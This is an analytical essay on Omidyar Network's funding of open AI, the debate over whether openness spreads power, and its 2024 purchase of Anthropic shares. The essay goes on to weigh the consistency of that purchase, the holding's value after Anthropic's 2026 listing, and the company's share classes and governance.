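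Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists no awards for open models, training data or public computing power. Seven organisations received $500,000 each for other work, including journalism, guidance for universities and holding technology companies to account. One of them, AI Now, was funded to research how AI affects workers, the climate and government. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which will hold community discussions in libraries about AI. The fund also set aside $10 million for an open call for proposals that summer, but had not yet announced the call's subjects. Openness was evidently not the coalition's first priority, although two of its members had long supported it.

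### Whether openness spreads power

Omidyar Network funds open AI partly to stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Some critics of those companies doubt that openness can prevent this, an objection David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West set out in *Nature* in 2024. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal and co-founded AI Now, which West helps to lead.

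To build a leading model, a developer needs chips, data, skilled workers and a way to reach customers. Publishing the weights shares the finished model, but the developer keeps these resources. Outsiders who want to run the model often have to rent computers from large cloud companies, and the developer can use the outsiders' improvements in its own products. Widder, Whittaker and West accept that openness helps people examine and adapt models, but conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power.

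Open data has a similar weakness, because Google can download the Common Pile as easily as a university can, and has the computing power to do more with it. Pleias raised this concern in the Dataset Convening's proceedings. Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative has tried to prevent this problem with Institutional Books, a collection of almost one million public domain books. Users must give their contact details and may not use the books commercially, so Harvard can negotiate terms with large companies. But these limits also apply to startups and would keep the collection out of the Common Pile.

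One answer is to combine openness with public computing power. Omidyar Network argues that governments should own and control some AI infrastructure, so that it can serve social goals instead of profit and be available to startups, researchers and local communities. Public ownership answers the objection more directly than open weights do, because it changes who owns the computers. Omidyar Network's grants for the National AI Research Resource pilot and for public option proposals support this idea. It has also funded AI Now, which is not an enthusiast for open AI, giving it $150,000 in 2024 and approving another $200,000.

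A philanthropy can help design and promote public computing, but cannot pay for much of it. Omidyar Network (2026) reported that its foundation had $412.8 million in assets at the end of 2025. At the price Altman gave for GPT-4, the entire sum would pay to train about four such models. While he was chief executive, Kubzansky told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that philanthropies could not compete on capital spending and should instead pay for the "seat belts and catalytic converters" of AI, such as tools for detecting deepfakes and auditing models.

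By late 2026, the leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and none came from Omidyar Network's grantees.

This is not a failure by EleutherAI's own standard. It stopped trying to build the largest open models because, as Biderman said, "there are other people doing it" with much more money. It now focuses on work those developers often don't do, such as publishing training data. The supply of public training data has grown more slowly than the supply of public models.

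But Omidyar Network also wanted alternatives to the dominant companies, and people who want the strongest open models still depend on companies with large budgets and their own reasons for publishing them.

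## The Anthropic shares and the position on closed models

On 1 April 2024, Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, alongside the American grantmakers the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. The shares had belonged to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its assets.

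### The purchase

Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, had first tried to invest in Anthropic directly. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, he heard that the company was raising money and asked a contact there whether it would like an investor who cared about its mission as well as the returns. He was too late for that round, but soon learned that FTX's Anthropic shares were for sale. He called Darren Walker, the Ford Foundation's president, and then the heads of nearly a dozen other foundations. Some could not get approval before the auction deadline. A couple pulled out because their staff doubted that the investment would do any good and, as Kubzansky recalled, asked, "What do they need our money for?"

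Omidyar Network's announcement gives a figure of "just under 50,000 shares", which almost certainly covers its own purchase alone, though it can be read as the total for all three buyers. ImpactAlpha reported that the three paid a combined $7.5 million for just under 250,000 shares, with $5 million from Ford, $1.5 million from Omidyar Network and $1 million from Nathan Cummings. According to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, the FTX estate was selling 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 each. At that price, $1.5 million buys 50,000 shares. If the three buyers had received only 50,000 shares for their $7.5 million, they would have paid $150 each.

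Shivkumar's part in the purchase is unclear. He is probably responsible for the holding, given his duties and the mention of Anthropic in his official biography. But the announcement and ImpactAlpha's report do not mention him, and ImpactAlpha says Kubzansky made the approach and recruited the other foundations. Shivkumar may have assessed the deal, negotiated it or taken charge of the shares afterwards. Kubzansky and the organisation gave the public reasons for buying them.

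### The stated reasons

Kubzansky called Anthropic a company "recognized for its commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety". Omidyar Network also liked that Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic trains the model to follow, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on suggestions from 1,000 Americans. The suggestions give the public some say, but Anthropic chooses which to adopt. People who dislike the result cannot retrain Claude on other principles, as they could with an open-weight model.

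Omidyar Network was also attracted by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. It saw the trust as a "buffer against direct investor influence". It also hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect the company's safety priorities, even if they owned few shares. It was thinking of OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

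These two hopes conflict, because a trust that shields directors from investors who want faster profits also shields them from those who want more caution. Kubzansky did not expect much power, telling ImpactAlpha, "We're under no illusions." The foundations had no side agreements committing Anthropic to social goals, and their shares carried no special voting rights.

### Closed models or concentrated power

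About four months before the purchase, during the crisis at OpenAI, Omidyar Network published *Open AI saga raises important questions about the future of generative AI*. It objected that a few people in Silicon Valley held far too much power and that AI startups depended entirely on a few large technology companies for money, computing and access to customers. It suggested requiring the boards of generative AI companies, and their major investors, to publish safety commitments that civil society groups would audit.

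The statement does not discuss whether models should be open or closed. The policy priorities Omidyar Network published in 2025 include curbing the power of big technology companies and establishing public options, but not ending closed models. In its main statements, Omidyar Network treats openness as one way to spread power and does not oppose closed models as such.

Owning Anthropic shares is therefore compatible with Omidyar Network's position on closed models, but harder to reconcile with its complaint about dependence. At the time of the purchase, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google at least $2.5 billion. By June 2026, Google owned about 14% of the company and Amazon an estimated share in the mid-to-high teens, according to Fortune (2026).

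### The charge of inconsistency

A critic could argue that a funder of open AI models should not own shares in Anthropic. On this view, open models are necessary to stop a few companies from controlling AI, and buying the shares supports Anthropic's policy of keeping its strongest models closed.

Anthropic's models are closed. In August 2026, The Information described the chipmaker Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face as an effort to guide open-source AI "as a counterweight to Anthropic". Kubzansky's praise for Anthropic's transparency must refer to what it discloses about its principles and conduct, which is much less than a fully open release requires under the Columbia framework.

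It is less clear that open models are necessary. Widder, Whittaker and West doubt that openness alone spreads power, and Omidyar Network also relies on regulation, competition and public computing. If openness is only one of several useful methods, a funder can support it and still own part of a closed developer. The funder might also want the most capable models to stay closed for safety, while paying for smaller open models that researchers can study. Michele Jawando's call for "responsible open source AI" would fit such a policy.

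The seller was the FTX estate, as Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* also reported, so Anthropic received nothing from the sale. The claim that the purchase supported Anthropic financially is therefore mostly wrong. The three foundations together accounted for less than 1% of the sale. One Abu Dhabi investment company bought 16.6 million shares, and if Omidyar Network had not bought its 50,000, another bidder probably would have.

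Anthropic gained some credibility from the purchase, because three philanthropies had publicly vouched for its intentions when it was competing with OpenAI for customers and public trust. The foundations told ImpactAlpha that if Anthropic did not live up to its stated values, their names might contribute to "impact washing", in which a company looks more socially responsible than it is. Each said it was prepared to sell its shares in that case.

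The purchase also gave Omidyar Network a financial interest in Anthropic's success. A policy that favoured open models could reduce Anthropic's profits and therefore the value of the shares. This is a conflict of interest for an organisation that campaigns on AI policy, although $1.5 million was too little to matter much.

The charge therefore fails as a complaint about closed models, but it is harder to answer as a complaint about concentrated power. In 2024, Omidyar Network could reply that Anthropic was a challenger to OpenAI and made the market more competitive. On its undated investing page, Omidyar Network still calls for more "mission- and safety-driven disruptor companies". But Anthropic is now one of the powerful companies that new entrants have to challenge. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments to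 buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

### Several routes, and pressure from owners

One defence is that a funder unsure how AI will develop may sensibly back several routes. Omidyar Network spent six times as much on the Anthropic shares as on its $250,000 grant to EleutherAI. That does not prove that it cared more about Anthropic, because it could sell the shares and recover its money, perhaps with a profit, but could never recover the grant. The defence would be stronger if Omidyar Network had promised to spend any profit on open AI, but it does not appear to have done so.

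The other defence is that owners can press a company to behave better. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, Andrea Armeni of New York University argued that the foundations could "wield an outsized voice" and help ensure that Anthropic kept its public commitments. ImpactAlpha is not disinterested here, since Omidyar Network and Ford have sponsored some of its projects and Ford is an investor in it. The foundations had bought their shares without any rules guaranteeing them a voice at board level. In the same article, the corporate lawyer Susan Mac Cormac stressed that such investors need these rules.

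Kubzansky's main request was that workers have a say when their employers introduce AI. He accepted that AI would make some jobs redundant but thought it could make others more valuable and better paid, depending on who took part in the decisions. He suggested that Anthropic give its customers a guide to good practice.

Omidyar Network has since said that it and the other foundations are "helping Anthropic adhere to its social and mission commitments", but it gives no example. The closest match to Kubzansky's request came in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might help workers whom AI harms. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem. But helping workers after they are harmed is different from giving them a say beforehand, and Anthropic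 does not credit the foundations with the idea. Many other people were also worried about jobs by then, so the fund is weak evidence that the foundations had any influence.

Kubzansky asked for a voice for workers, not for weights, data or code, so his request would not have made Anthropic's models any more open even if the company had granted it in full. The chance to press a company to improve its conduct may justify owning the shares, but it does little to connect the shares with Omidyar Network's work on openness.

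### The holding after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They ended their first day of trading at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The company had split each ordinary share into ten in September, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported. If Omidyar Network kept all its shares, and there was no other split, it would have just under 500,000, worth about $48 million at that closing price. The conflict of interest is no longer trivial at this value, which is around 32 times what Omidyar Network paid and more than its foundation gave away in the whole of 2024. It would also cover EleutherAI's early 2025 budget for at least 16 years, before any tax.

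Omidyar Network does not appear to have said whether it kept the shares. It describes its work with Anthropic in the present tense, alongside its policy priorities for 2025, so it probably still held them that year. Anthropic (2026) first proposed a sale in which existing shareholders offered 23.6 million shares, but The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) names only the company and its seven co-founders as sellers. Omidyar Network therefore probably did not sell in the offering, though it could have sold privately before then.

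Any Anthropic shares Omidyar Network still has give it almost no power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, describes several classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
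| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

Omidyar Network would most likely hold Class A shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that holders of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. Omidyar Network's 500,000 shares would be roughly 0.003% of the company. Class A votes would matter more if the co-founders disagreed, because the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes when a majority of them cannot agree. The special share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

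The new structure partly supports Omidyar Network's reasons for investing. The trust now elects most of the board, and Amazon and Google have almost no votes despite their large stakes, though Anthropic can still depend on them for money and computing. However, Mowshowitz notes that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body but not a body for AI safety. Its members in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank. Seven co-founders and at most five trustees therefore have most of the formal control, which conflicts with Omidyar Network's aim that power over AI should rest with "the many, not the few".

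Small shareholders can still sell, and selling is easier now that anyone can trade the stock. Selling 500,000 shares would hardly affect Anthropic's finances, but a former supporter's public explanation might embarrass the company. In 2024, the foundations said they would leave if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values. Keeping Claude closed would not be such a failure, because openness was not among the values that Omidyar Network gave as its reasons for buying the shares.
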